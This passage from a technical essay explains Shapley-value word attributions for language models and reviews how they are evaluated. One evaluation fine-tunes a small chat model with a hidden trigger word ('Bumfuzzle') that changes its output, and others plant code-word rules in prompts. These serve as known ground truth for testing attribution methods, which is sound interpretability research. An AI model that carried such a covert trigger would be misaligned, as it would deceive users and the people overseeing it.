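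The credits for the report "No fire" are harder to interpret. "Fire" gets +2 toward evacuating, although the agent waits and would also wait if "fire" were missing. The credit comes entirely from the prompt in which "fire" appears without "no", which is a different message from the one the agent received. The credit is defensible as a description of the rule, since "fire" pushes toward evacuating and "no" cancels the push, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the agent treated this report as a sign of danger.

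In "Alarm test", the effect of "alarm" changes sign. By itself the word suggests danger, but next to "test" it indicates that the noise is planned. The two effects cancel, so "alarm" gets zero credit although the agent reacts to it. For scores that measure a model's prediction error, *Null importance* (2026) discusses both such cancellation and the reverse case, in which a feature can make no difference to the full model but still earn credit in smaller coalitions. "Fire" and "smoke" both earn credit this way when either word alone is enough to determine the agent's choice.

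Also reporting the alone effect and the left-out effect helps a good deal, and for 49 words it takes only 100 prompts, including the reference and the complete text. But all three numbers for one word still don't identify the rule. The agent evacuates when the partner of "fire" is "smoke" and waits when it is "no", but "fire" has the same row in the table (2, 4 and 0) in both cases, and only the partner's row differs.

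### Interactions between pairs

The interaction between two words is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. It distinguishes rules that give the words the same credits. The interaction is 4 − (4 + 4) = −4 when either "fire" or "smoke" is enough, and 4 − (0 + 0) = +4 when the agent needs both "fire" and "nearby".

"No fire" also has an interaction of −4, so a negative interaction can mean either that two words duplicate each other or that one cancels the other. But with two words, the two credits and the interaction together determine the whole game. Subtracting half the interaction from a word's credit gives the word's effect on its own. For "fire", this is 2 + 2 = 4 when the other word is "smoke" and 2 − 2 = 0 when it is "nearby".

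In a longer text, the interaction between two words depends on which other words are present, so it has to be an average too. The usual choice is the Shapley interaction index,

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\Big],$$

where the bracket is the interaction of words $i$ and $j$ when the words in $S$ are already present. With only two words, $S$ is empty and the formula gives −4 and +4 as before.

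shapiq is a software library that computes such interactions. The example in shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* uses a model that rates film reviews and the sentence "I really loved this amazing film". The Shapley values are 0.156 for "amazing", 0.147 for "loved" and 0.137 for "really". It would be odd if "really" were positive by itself, and one would guess that it mostly strengthens "loved". The word scores can't confirm this, but the interaction between "really" and "loved" could.

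Interactions can't simply be added to a list of Shapley values, because each word's Shapley value already includes half of its interaction with another word. For "fire" and "smoke", the Shapley values of 2 and 2 and the interaction of −4 sum to 0 instead of 4. The k-SII option in shapiq avoids this double counting. With two words, it lists the effect of each word alone and their interaction, here 4, 4 and −4, which sum to 4.

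The main drawback of interactions is how many there are to estimate and read. Six words have 15 pairs, and 49 words have 1,176. All the estimates can use the same scored prompts, and the shapiq example allows 50 evaluations both for the word scores and for the interactions. But with more unknowns, the same number of prompts gives less precise estimates. SPEX, a method for longer texts, assumes that only a few interactions are large and searches for those. This saves a lot of work if the assumption holds, as it would for an agent with a few keyword rules. The search would miss much of the effect if it came from many combinations that each contributed a little.

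Word scores and pairwise interactions also cannot always distinguish two agents. Suppose an agent's score rises by 4 only when "fire", "nearby" and "now" are all present. Each word has a Shapley value of 4/3, and each pair has an interaction of 2. A second agent has the same values and interactions, although each word alone lowers its score by 2/3, any two together raise it by 2/3, and all three together raise it by 4. The analyst needs the three-word interaction to tell these agents apart. With seven words, there are 127 nonempty combinations, but word scores and pairwise interactions provide only 28 numbers.

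### Word order

Masking leaves the remaining words in place, so every prompt in the standard game has them in their original order. The words "not" and "safe" therefore get the same credits whether an agent reacts only to "not safe" or to both words in any order. If the phrase adds 4 to the score, each word gets 2 in both cases.

*Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) makes each word's position a separate player. The method shuffles the words whose positions are absent among the places left free, and averages the scores. "Not safe" then has four players. With both words present but neither position, the method averages the scores for "not safe" and "safe not", which gives a value of 2. If one position is also present, the other word has only one place to go, so the value is 4. The Shapley values are 1.83 for each word and 0.17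 for each position. For an agent that ignores order, they are 2 for each word and 0 for each position. The method therefore distinguishes the two agents, though the positions get little credit in a two-word text because fixing one word's place also fixes the other's.

Lu and Datta tested order-sensitive Shapley values on three networks they had trained on sequences of eight symbols. One was trained to detect a repeated symbol at the start of the sequence, another a repeated symbol in adjacent places, and the third any repeated symbol. They then gave all three networks sequences that begin with the same symbol twice. Standard Shapley values were identical for the three networks, with equal credit for the two copies and none for the other six symbols. The order-sensitive values gave credit to positions in the sequence only for the two networks whose task depended on where the copies were.

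One version of the language model BERT, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, wrongly accepts that "The doctors visited the lawyers" implies "The lawyers visited the doctors". Order-sensitive Shapley values showed that the presence of the words counted strongly toward this answer, while their order counted only weakly against it. Additional training examples made the model more accurate on such sentences, but the values showed that its use of word order had not fundamentally improved.

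Shuffling can preserve words' absolute positions or only their order relative to each other. Comparing the two can reveal that a model relies on a word's distance from the start. Lu and Datta found that BERT did this when matching verbs to distant subjects, and that inserting one symbol at the front of a sentence could cause an error.

The method doubles the number of players, so the seven-word smoke report has 16,384 coalitions instead of 128, and many of them need several shuffles. Shuffled prompts, like masked ones, are also unfamiliar text. Lu and Datta accept this because they want to know how the model processes order, even in sentences that nobody would write. They also work out the extreme case of a model that gives the same neutral answer to every shuffled text. In a long text, the positions then share almost all the credit equally, which shows that order matters but not which part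 of the order.

### One model, several games

The uniqueness theorem applies to a game that has already been defined, so it doesn't determine how to turn a model into a game. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several ways researchers have done this and shows that they can give very different credits for the same prediction.

Different ways of filling in absent words can disagree about a word that the model ignores. Suppose the building agent adds 4 to the score for "fire" and ignores "flames", and the report contains both. If underscores replace absent words, the Shapley values are 4 for "fire" and 0 for "flames". If a second language model fills the gaps instead, it might restore an absent "fire" half the time when "flames" is present and never otherwise. The presence of "flames" then raises the expected score by 2 when "fire" is absent.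 The Shapley values become 3 for "fire" and 1 for "flames", even though the agent would make the same choice whatever replaced "flames".

Sundararajan and Najmi saw this happen with a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes using only three of ten measurements. When they scored each coalition by averaging over patients who matched on the measurements present, the other seven also received credit. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a particular feature.

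Others want unused features to receive credit. Kumar and colleagues describe the argument that one feature can stand in for another, as in redlining, where a neighborhood stands in for its residents' race. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports the same split among specialists. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend breaking the link between features for almost all purposes, because preserving it means confusing association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer to preserve the link in risk management, because breaking it tests the model on combinations that never occur. A fixed placeholder produces odd prompts, but it seems the better choice for someone asking which words this agent reacted to, because the credit that "flames" gets from gap-filling reflects how people write reports.

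Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces each absent feature with its value in one chosen input, the baseline. For example, each absent word might be replaced with an underscore. They prove that Baseline Shapley is the only method with a certain set of properties, which are defined in terms of the model itself, not just the game. One is that a feature the model ignores always gets zero. Some others, such as giving a temperature the same credit in Celsius and Fahrenheit, concern numerical inputs and have no obvious counterpart for words. The proposal leaves the choice of baseline open. Sundararajan and Najmi grant that there is sometimes no compelling choice, and suggest averaging over several baselines in that case.

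Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem has three conditions and wrongly omits symmetry as redundant. Adding the features in one fixed order and crediting each with the change it makes also meets the three conditions. In the first smoke example, adding "smoke" before "spreading" gives them 1 and 2 instead of the Shapley values of 2 and 1. These credits also add up to 3, give nothing to absent words, and never fall when a word's contributions rise. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) repairs the theorem by adding a form of symmetry as a fourth condition. The repaired theorem still doesn't establish which game to use.

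Kumar and colleagues show that Shapley values depend on which features count as players, even when two features always carry the same information. Suppose an agent needs "nearby" and "fire", and "flames" occurs in exactly the same reports as "fire", so a gap-filler can always restore either from the other. With "nearby" and "fire" as the only players, each gets 2. If "flames" is also a player, "nearby" gets 2.67 and the other two get 0.67 each, although the agent and the report are the same. They point out that two fairness audits of one model could disagree solely because they used different players.

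*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses knowledge about causes to restrict the orders in which features are added, for example by allowing only those in which a cause comes before its effects. If "flames" is known to follow from "fire", it is always added after "fire" and gets no credit. If all the permitted orders count equally, "nearby" still gets 2.67 in this example and "fire" gets 1.33, so the other credits don't return to what they were without "flames", contrary to what Kumar and colleagues state. The method also requires the analyst to know which features cause which, and it is rarely clear that one word of a report caused another.

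They also criticize additivity, the property that forces joint effects to be divided equally. Consider a score that multiplies several independent inputs, each of which averages zero. The expected score is zero unless every input is known, so the inputs always receive equal credit, even if one is a hundred times larger than another. This is the numerical version of a rule that needs both "fire" and "nearby". But Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that giving up additivity has a drawback. One alternative that keeps the other properties divides the total equally among all features that have any effect, so in a linear model, a feature with a tiny coefficient gets as much credit as one with a huge coefficient. Additivity suits models that add up their inputs, but applying it to other models means dividing credit for joint effects equally.

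### From credit to "what if"

People often want to know what would have happened if the input had been different, and Shapley values can mislead them about this. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0, and someone whose $x$ is 1 has a score of 2, so $x$ gets a credit of +2. This person might try to raise their score by increasing $x$ further, but 2 is the maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower it.

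Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that meets two conditions. The credits must add up to the model's score minus its average score on a set of baseline inputs. When the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input must also get the credit it would get if its function were the whole model. Shapley values meet both conditions.

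The idea of the proof is easiest to see with an agent that reads only one input, the temperature in the stairwell. The credit for a reading of 30 degrees must equal the agent's score at 30 degrees minus its average score over the baseline readings. Suppose two agents both have a score of 2 at 30 degrees, but around that point one agent's score rises with the temperature and the other's falls. We can change each agent's scores at distant temperatures until its average is 0. The reading then has a credit of 2 for both agents, although a small rise in temperature would raise one agent's score and lower the other's.

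If someone judges from the credit alone whether the score is rising or falling, their chance of being right about the rising agent and their chance of being right about the falling agent add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any two kinds of behavior near the input, under two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously, with some baseline inputs outside the range in question. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to allow different scores elsewhere without changing those near the input. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption.

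The theorem concerns the worst case, and credits may be more reliable for trained networks than for networks built to defeat the method. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five data tables and three image collections. They used credits to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the immediate surroundings of the input sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images. None of the experiments used text, and they tested small changes in a number or a pixel's brightness, so they don't measure how well a word's credit predicts the effect of removing it.

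The theorem doesn't directly cover that question either. A word with one fixed placeholder is either present or absent, but the proof needs inputs that are continuous or can at least take more than a few values. A similar result for words follows from simple arithmetic. With two words, a word's credit is the average of its alone effect and its left-out effect, so any credit is compatible with any left-out effect. For example, a word with a credit of +2 can have a left-out effect of −3 if its alone effect is 7, so removing it from the report would raise the score. Without other information about the agent, the credit doesn't determine whether removing the word would make evacuation more or less likely.

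Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten numerical features, if its output can't change too abruptly. Tests on words can need far fewer. Measuring the effect of leaving out each of 49 words takes 50 prompts, and finding out what the agent would have done had the report said "steam" instead of "smoke" takes one. Shapley values remain useful as a summary of many such changes, but an analyst interested in a particular change has no reason to infer its effect from them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that did make such an inference, treating Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results for patient survival.

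### Credit for irrelevant words

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with logic-based explanations. These explanations are minimal sets of features that guarantee the model's answer whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. In the report "No fire", the word "no" guarantees that the agent waits. "Fire" guarantees nothing on its own and adds nothing to "no", so it is irrelevant by this definition, yet it gets a credit of +2.

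One of their examples has three yes-or-no features and can be restated as a decision about evacuating a building. An agent evacuates a staffed building only if a guard reports a fire, and an empty building only if a smoke sensor goes off. Today the building is staffed, the guard reports nothing and the sensor goes off, so the agent waits. The first two facts guarantee this decision, and no minimal explanation includes the sensor.

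Huang and Marques-Silva score a coalition of known facts by the share of cases in which the agent evacuates when the other facts could go either way. That share is 1/2 with nothing known and 0 with everything known. The Shapley values are −0.375 for the guard's silence, −0.25 for the staff and +0.125 for the sensor. The sensor is irrelevant but still gets credit, though its value is smaller in size than the others. A fixed baseline doesn't solve the problem. If the baseline is an empty building with no report and a silent sensor, the sensor gets +0.5, the staff −0.5 and the guard's silence 0, because the silence is the same in the baseline. The irrelevant sensor then gets more credit than the guard's silence, which is relevant.

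*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features, there are functions for which Shapley values give irrelevant features more credit than relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the use of Shapley values in explanation fundamentally flawed. It argues that some sets of features should not count as coalitions, although game theory accepts all coalitions.

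One can reply that an irrelevant feature in this sense is not a null player. The sensor would determine the choice if the building were empty, and "fire" would determine it if "no" were missing. A Shapley value includes such cases by design. Whether that is misleading depends on the question. Giving the sensor some credit helps explain how the agent uses it in general, but "the building was staffed and the guard reported nothing" is a better defense of today's decision.

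In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) later attributed the problem to the game instead of the Shapley value. They propose other ways to score a coalition, and state that their new definition avoids all the known unsatisfactory cases. A simple game of this kind gives a coalition a value of 1 if its words guarantee the agent's actual choice and 0 otherwise. For "No fire", this gives "no" a credit of 1 and "fire" 0, as Huang and Marques-Silva would want.

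The credits in this game don't show what happens when a word is removed, though. If "fire" or "smoke" alone guarantees evacuation, each word gets 1/2. If only "fire" and "nearby" together guarantee it, each word also gets 1/2. Removing one word ends the guarantee only in the second case. The credits also no longer show which action a word made more likely, since adding a word can never undo a guarantee and so no credit is negative.

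Computation is another obstacle, because showing that some words guarantee the choice requires ruling out every exception. That is feasible for the 128 versions of the smoke report with each word present or masked, but not for every possible replacement of every word. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) considers scores that add up a feature's appearances in minimal sufficient sets, and concludes that counting these sets is intractable for almost any interesting class of classifiers. Even for very simple classifiers, deciding whether a feature is relevant is computationally hard, so no measure that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features can be computed efficiently in general.

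### Transformers and retrained models

Most language models are transformers, neural networks built around a step called attention, which combines information from different words. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024), Leemann and colleagues argue that transformers can't represent a score that is simply a sum of one number per word. The reason is that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose a simplified model just averages the values of its words, and "fire" has a value of 4 and "today" has a value of 0. Then "fire" and "fire fire" both score 4, and "fire today" scores 2. If the model added the values instead, "fire fire" would score 8 and "fire today" would score 4.

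This suggests that interactions are normal in these models, even when the task has no rule like "fire and nearby". It doesn't make Shapley values invalid, since they don't require the model to be a sum. Actual models have many layers and keep track of positions, which may bring them closer to a sum, so the size of the interactions has to be measured in each model. Leemann and colleagues propose giving each word two numbers instead of one, a value and a weight in the average. In the simplified model, this would show that "today" has no value of its own but dilutes the effect of "fire".

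*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that nearly always occur together. If "fire" and "flames" appear in the same training reports, one copy of the building agent might learn to rely mostly on "fire" and another mostly on "flames", and both could perform equally well. A ranking that is faithful to each copy has to put a different word first for each, so it can't be stable across copies. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two words unranked. The proof is four lines long and assumes little more than the existence of such equally good models.

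The result doesn't rule out a faithful ranking of the words for one particular agent. It matters when someone treats the ranking as a fact about the task, or expects it to stay the same after an update. If the developer retrains the agent and "flames" replaces "fire" at the top of the list, the two versions may still make the same choice on almost every report they receive. They would differ on the rare report that mentions only one of the two words.

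## Experiments in which the decisive words are known in advance

The keyword rules worked out by hand were for imaginary agents. With a trained network, people rarely know which words determined an answer, so they have nothing to check the credits against. Researchers therefore add an unusual word to some texts and arrange for that word, or a combination of words, to determine the output. After confirming that the model follows this rule, they check whether the attribution method ranks those words first.

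Confirming that the model reacts to a planted word is as important as planting it. If a model was supposed to react to "velvet" but ignores it, a method that gives "velvet" no credit is right, but a test without this check would count that as an error. Passing such a test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because a planted word is rare and has an all-or-nothing effect, whereas an ordinary report may contain ten words that each have a slight influence.

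### Rules written into the question

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, planted rules for five current *decision models* with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. A decision model reads a text and a question with a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The building agent's score can be computed from these probabilities alone.

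The texts were routine notes about hospital patients, and the model normally rated them "immediate", the most urgent level, with a probability below 0.02. An extra rule in the question required the model to answer "immediate" if the note included certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The method removed words from the note but left the question intact. An agent with a keyword rule in its instructions would be in the same position.

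For some of the 86 notes, a single code word triggered the rule. Other rules accepted any one of two or three words, or required two together. Some notes also contained a decoy, a word that the prompt mentioned but that did not trigger the rule. Delaunay asked about each note twice, once as a choice among levels of urgency and once as a yes-or-no question. The smallest model followed the rule in only 33.7% of these trials, so in most of its trials the code words were not the correct explanation of its choice.

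When any one of several code words was enough to decide the action, interactions between pairs of words revealed the rule in 89.3% to 100% of cases with log-odds as the score, and in 57.1% to 82.1% with probability. The suite has only 28 notes with such rules. When two words had to occur together, the two scores did about equally well. Delaunay attributes the difference in the first case to the way probabilities are compressed near one, which is also one of Mohammadi's reasons for using log-odds.

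Log-odds won't always do better on such rules. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and each of two code words adds 7, whether or not the other is present. Either word alone changes the answer, but the two have no interaction on the log-odds scale. They have a strong negative interaction on the probability scale, because the first word brings the probability close to 1 and the second can then raise it only slightly.

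### Triggers trained into the model

A model can ignore a rule in its prompt, so Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, trained the rule into the model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to answer any prompt containing the word "Bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character and to answer other prompts as before. A second version, which they trained harder, reacted to the trigger more reliably but lost some of its general abilities.

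They then measured how much of the positive credit went to the trigger:

| Method | Standard version | Version trained harder |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

LIME, like KernelSHAP, fits a linear model to masked prompts, but it gives more weight to prompts that resemble the original. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the actual one. The printed formula divides the trigger's credit by the total positive credit of the other tokens. If the trigger received all the positive credit, the score would then be infinite instead of 1, so the total presumably includes the trigger.

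In the version trained harder, sampled orders gave the trigger about twice as much positive credit as all the other tokens together. This put the trigger first, but removing one token at a time did better still. Even exact Shapley values could produce such a gap between the two methods. Suppose the log-probability of "evacuate" is −14 with every word masked, each of four ordinary words adds 2, and "fire" raises it to 0 whichever of them are present. An ordinary word then matters only in the half of the orders where it comes before "fire", so each gets a credit of 1 and "fire" gets 10, or 71% of the total. If we instead remove one word at a time from the complete report, only removing "fire" has any effect, so it gets 100%. The ordinary words get Shapley credit for making an extremely unlikely answer slightly less unlikely, since the probability of "evacuate" never exceeds 0.25% without "fire".

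The low figure for KernelSHAP needs another explanation, because KernelSHAP and sampled orders estimate the same values. The sample probably had too few coalitions. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the result to the linear fit, which they say works poorly when the model isn't linear, but a fit over all coalitions gives the exact Shapley values for any model. The same gap appeared in a tiny network they built by hand to output "true" only when all ten of its inputs are true. There, the mean squared error was 0.355 for KernelSHAP and 0.010 for sampled orders. Ten inputs form only 1,024 coalitions, so all of them can be scored. When a real prompt has too many coalitions for that, an analyst can still rerun KernelSHAP with a larger sample and see whether the credits change.

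In the standard version, all five methods gave the trigger less than a tenth of the credit. This is not enough to conclude that they failed. Removing the trigger is the most direct check of whether the response depends on it, and by that measure the trigger accounted for only 8% of the positive credit. Removing other tokens evidently affected the response too, so the trigger may not have been the only token that deserved credit.

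All these tests insert a word, but an agent may also react to missing words, such as an "all clear" that usually ends a report. Word scores can't credit a word that isn't there. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a model's internal features, where SHAP did little better than chance at finding the features affected by a removal but much better after an insertion.

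### Shortcuts made of one or two words

The procedure of planting, confirming and ranking is older than these models. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set it out for text classifiers, using two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. They added examples with made-up tokens that determined the label, which enlarged each collection by 20%. They tried three kinds of shortcut:

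- With a single token, "#0" or "#1" gives away the label by itself.
- With a token in context, "#0" or "#1" counts only if another special token is also in the text.
- With an ordered pair, both tokens are present and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the two-word shortcuts, they also put single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that a special token alone would not mark a text as artificial. They trained one copy of each network on the enlarged collection and another on the original. On new texts whose labels followed the shortcut, the copy trained on the enlarged collection was right at least 99.7% of the time, and the other was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Nothing else in the texts predicted the label, so the more accurate copy must have used the planted tokens.

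Bastings and colleagues tested LIME and several gradient-based methods, but no Shapley method. Gradient-based methods measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT, with the range across the three collections. Where a shortcut has two tokens, a value of 0.5 can mean that the method usually found one of them.

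| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token as blank | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

The ranking of the methods depended on the network. For an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, while gradient size found only about half of the tokens in two-word shortcuts. For BERT, LIME found almost all the single-token shortcuts but missed many of the pairs, so a test with one planted word can make a method look better than it is.

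LIME is the closest of these methods to KernelSHAP, but it weights the masked texts differently, so its results can't substitute for KernelSHAP's. In theory, exact Shapley values give equal credit to two tokens that affect the model's choice only when both are present. An estimate from a sample of coalitions could miss one of them, and a test would be needed to find out how often that happens.

### Deletion tests

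An ordinary prompt contains no planted word, so researchers often test a ranking by deletion. They remove the words with the most credit and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls, which they call *comprehensiveness*. They may also keep only those words and measure how far the probability falls, which they call *sufficiency*. A good ranking should give a large fall when the words are removed and a small one when only they are kept. Researchers commonly average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words.

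A deletion test relies on the same unfamiliar prompts as SHAP. If the building agent responds erratically to underscores, its Shapley values may perfectly match the results of a deletion test that also uses underscores, yet neither would be evidence of how the agent responds to a normal report.

Delaunay ran deletion tests on the smallest decision model. In one task, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the average fall in probability when words were either deleted or replaced with a mask marker:

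| How the words were ranked | Deleted | Replaced with a marker |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| Left-out effect | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| At random | 0.195 | 0.297 |

Replacing randomly chosen words with the marker lowered the probability by 0.297, half again as much as deleting them did. Much of that drop presumably comes from the strangeness of the marker rather than the missing words. KernelSHAP's advantage over a random ranking shrinks from 0.46 to 0.29 when words are replaced with the marker instead of deleted. *ICE* (2026) likewise concludes that whether an explanation is judged faithful depends on how the test removes words. It also tried filling the gaps with other text, and warns that the new text can carry some of the same information as the removed words, which would make a faithful explanation look worse.

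Across four models, KernelSHAP did significantly better when applied to log-odds than to probabilities if the test measured the fall in log-odds. The two did not differ significantly if the test measured the fall in probability. So a method can do well partly because it uses the same scale as the test.

With patient notes, the model was more confident when it saw only the words KernelSHAP ranked highest than when it saw the complete note, by an average of 0.11 on the yes-or-no question. Delaunay's explanation is that neutral sentences dilute the model's certainty. That may be right, but it means the test measured how the model reacts to a list of alarming words, and nurses don't write notes in that form.

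A deletion test can count against correct Shapley values. When "smoke" and "flames" are each enough for the agent to evacuate, removing only the top-ranked word doesn't change the agent's choice, even though the agent does react to that word.

### Words that people have marked

Another common test compares the highest-ranked words with a *rationale*, the words that people marked as the reason for the right answer. The test itself requires no masking, but it measures agreement with what people find relevant, which may differ from what the model used. Suppose the building agent evacuates because of the word "stairwell", which often appeared alongside fires in the reports it learned from. A person would mark "smoke", so the test would score an unfaithful explanation that credits "smoke" above a faithful one that credits "stairwell".

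Alexander (2023), in *Impacts of Model Choice in XAI*, compared SHAP's highest-ranked words with the words people had marked in film reviews, for convolutional networks (which process a few neighboring words at a time), LSTMs and transformers. Agreement was low for all three, with the best F1 scores between 0.13 and 0.18 out of 1. F1 combines the share of SHAP's highest-ranked words that people had marked with the share of marked words that were among SHAP's highest-ranked.

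Each network had one part that selected words and another that judged the review from those words. Alexander trained 400 versions of each type, kept the 40 most accurate, and retrained those without the penalties that had shaped the selection. In the convolutional networks, this raised the agreement from 0.131 to 0.140, a statistically significant increase, while accuracy stayed at 77%. The other two types showed no significant difference. Alexander concludes that a model's structure can affect how well SHAP explains it.

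The result allows a simpler explanation. Two networks can be equally accurate and still rely on different words, in which case SHAP *should* give them different credits. Two other results suggest that agreement with people is a poor measure of quality here. The LSTMs agreed best with the human marks but were the least accurate, at 72%. Convolutional networks that used pretrained word embeddings were about five percentage points less accurate than those that learned their own, yet their agreement with people was 0.026 higher.

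Deletion and rationale tests can disagree, as they did for Delaunay's patient notes. A program assembled the notes and recorded which sentences contained the warning signs that justified the correct answer. In the notes that the model classified correctly, 55 to 56% of the words with the largest left-out effects came from those sentences, compared with 48 to 49% of the top words from KernelSHAP with either score and about 33% from a random ranking. KernelSHAP had done better than the left-out effect on the deletion tests for the same kind of note.

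Neither test settles which method is more faithful, because the program identified the words that justified the answer, and the model may have used others to reach it. A third of the notes also contained an alarming but irrelevant sentence, for example about a very worried family. Words from these sentences made up 12 to 19% of the top-ranked words, depending on the method, compared with about 25% in a random ranking. The lower share is reassuring, but if such a sentence did influence the model's choice, a faithful method should rank its words near the top.

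### Agreement across translations

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, designed a test that needs neither masked prompts nor human marks. They gave multilingual models the same pair of sentences in English and in translation, and asked whether the second sentence follows from the first. They then matched each English word to its translation and computed how closely the two rankings of credits agreed. They reasoned that a model should treat a sentence and its translation alike, so a faithful method should credit matching words.

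Averaged over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, sampled Shapley values had a correlation of 0.23 when the score was the probability of the top answer, and 0.27 when it was the prediction error. The other methods that mask words did worse. With the probability as the score, removing one word at a time reached 0.15 and LIME reached 0.04. The best gradient method reached 0.72. Zaman and Belinkov note that gradient methods also tended to beat masking methods in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, by Atanasova and colleagues (2020).

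This result doesn't show that Shapley values were less faithful to the model's decisions. One of the methods measures only how active the neurons in one layer are for each word, without using the answer, and it still reached 0.70. Any method that consistently favored long words or nouns might also agree across languages, so a high correlation is weak evidence that a method has found the words that mattered. A faithful method can also score low if the model processes German differently from English, but a low correlation is still a reason to look for sampling errors.

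### A game in code

Even a correct ranking does not show what a word meant to the model. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, studied this question with text adventures, in which the player reads a description such as "You are in the living room" and types a command such as "move rug". Their agent was a small recurrent network, similar to an LSTM, which learned each game by trial and error. For one version, they replaced every description and command with a meaningless code. The codes stayed the same throughout the game, so the agent could recognize a situation it had met before, but it could not tell from the code that the situation involved a rug.

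The agent with codes did at least as well overall as the one that read the text, with an average final score over 12 games of 25% of the maximum, compared with 21%. It did worse only in *Zork I*, where it scored 35.5 points compared with 39.4. In *Pentari* it scored 51.9 compared with 26.5. A third version, which saw the commands in words but only the name of the current location, averaged 12%. The agent evidently needed to tell situations apart but didn't need to understand the descriptions. When random events varied from one attempt to the next, the agents with and without codes both scored about 17%.

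Yao and colleagues' result bears on how to read Shapley values, although they did not compute any. An agent that uses a description only to recognize a situation could react strongly if "lantern" were missing, because it would no longer recognize the description. "Lantern" would then get a large credit, and a reader would naturally assume that the agent had learned what lanterns are for.

The experiment made such memorization easy because the agent trained and played on the same game and chose from a list of valid commands. A language model has learned how people use words from a great deal of text, so we shouldn't assume that it reads a report as a string of codes. But the planted rules show that current models can also use a word as a mere signal. "Velvet" can make a patient urgent only because of a rule in the question. If the code word had been "bleeding", its credit could have been the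 same whether the model understood the injury or merely matched the word.

Credits alone can't distinguish these cases, but testing the agent on a few rewritten reports can help. The analyst could replace "smoke" with "fumes", which should still lead the building agent to evacuate, and then submit "Smoked salmon served in the canteen", which should not. If the agent waits when it reads about fumes but evacuates when it reads about salmon, it is reacting to the word rather than the danger.

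## Audits of choices made by released language models

Nobody knows in advance which words decide a released model's answer, and outsiders usually can't retrain the model to follow a planted rule, but they can score many versions of a prompt. Mohammadi did this on a large scale for choices between two products. The study is a single-author preprint that first appeared in spring 2024, and its fourth version is dated November 2026.

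Market researchers have begun putting survey questions to language models instead of people. In a choice experiment, they describe two products by a few attributes, such as price and travel time, ask the respondent to choose one, and work out from many answers how much each attribute matters to the respondent. This works only if the answers depend on the products and not on how the researcher phrased the question.

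### Two flights and 49 players

The main question is which of two flights from Chicago to Atlanta the model prefers. Flight A costs 200 dollars and takes 5 hours, while Flight B costs 350 dollars and takes 2 hours. The last line is an instruction to answer with a single letter, A or B. The score is the log-odds of "A", so a word with positive credit favors Flight A and a word with negative credit favors Flight B.

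Each flight has one of two prices and one of two travel times, which gives 16 versions of the question. The one above is task 7, one of two in which the cheaper flight is slower. In ten others, one flight is better on price, travel time or both, and worse on neither. In the remaining four, the flights are identical. Mohammadi also wrote 16 questions about hotels and 16 about phones.

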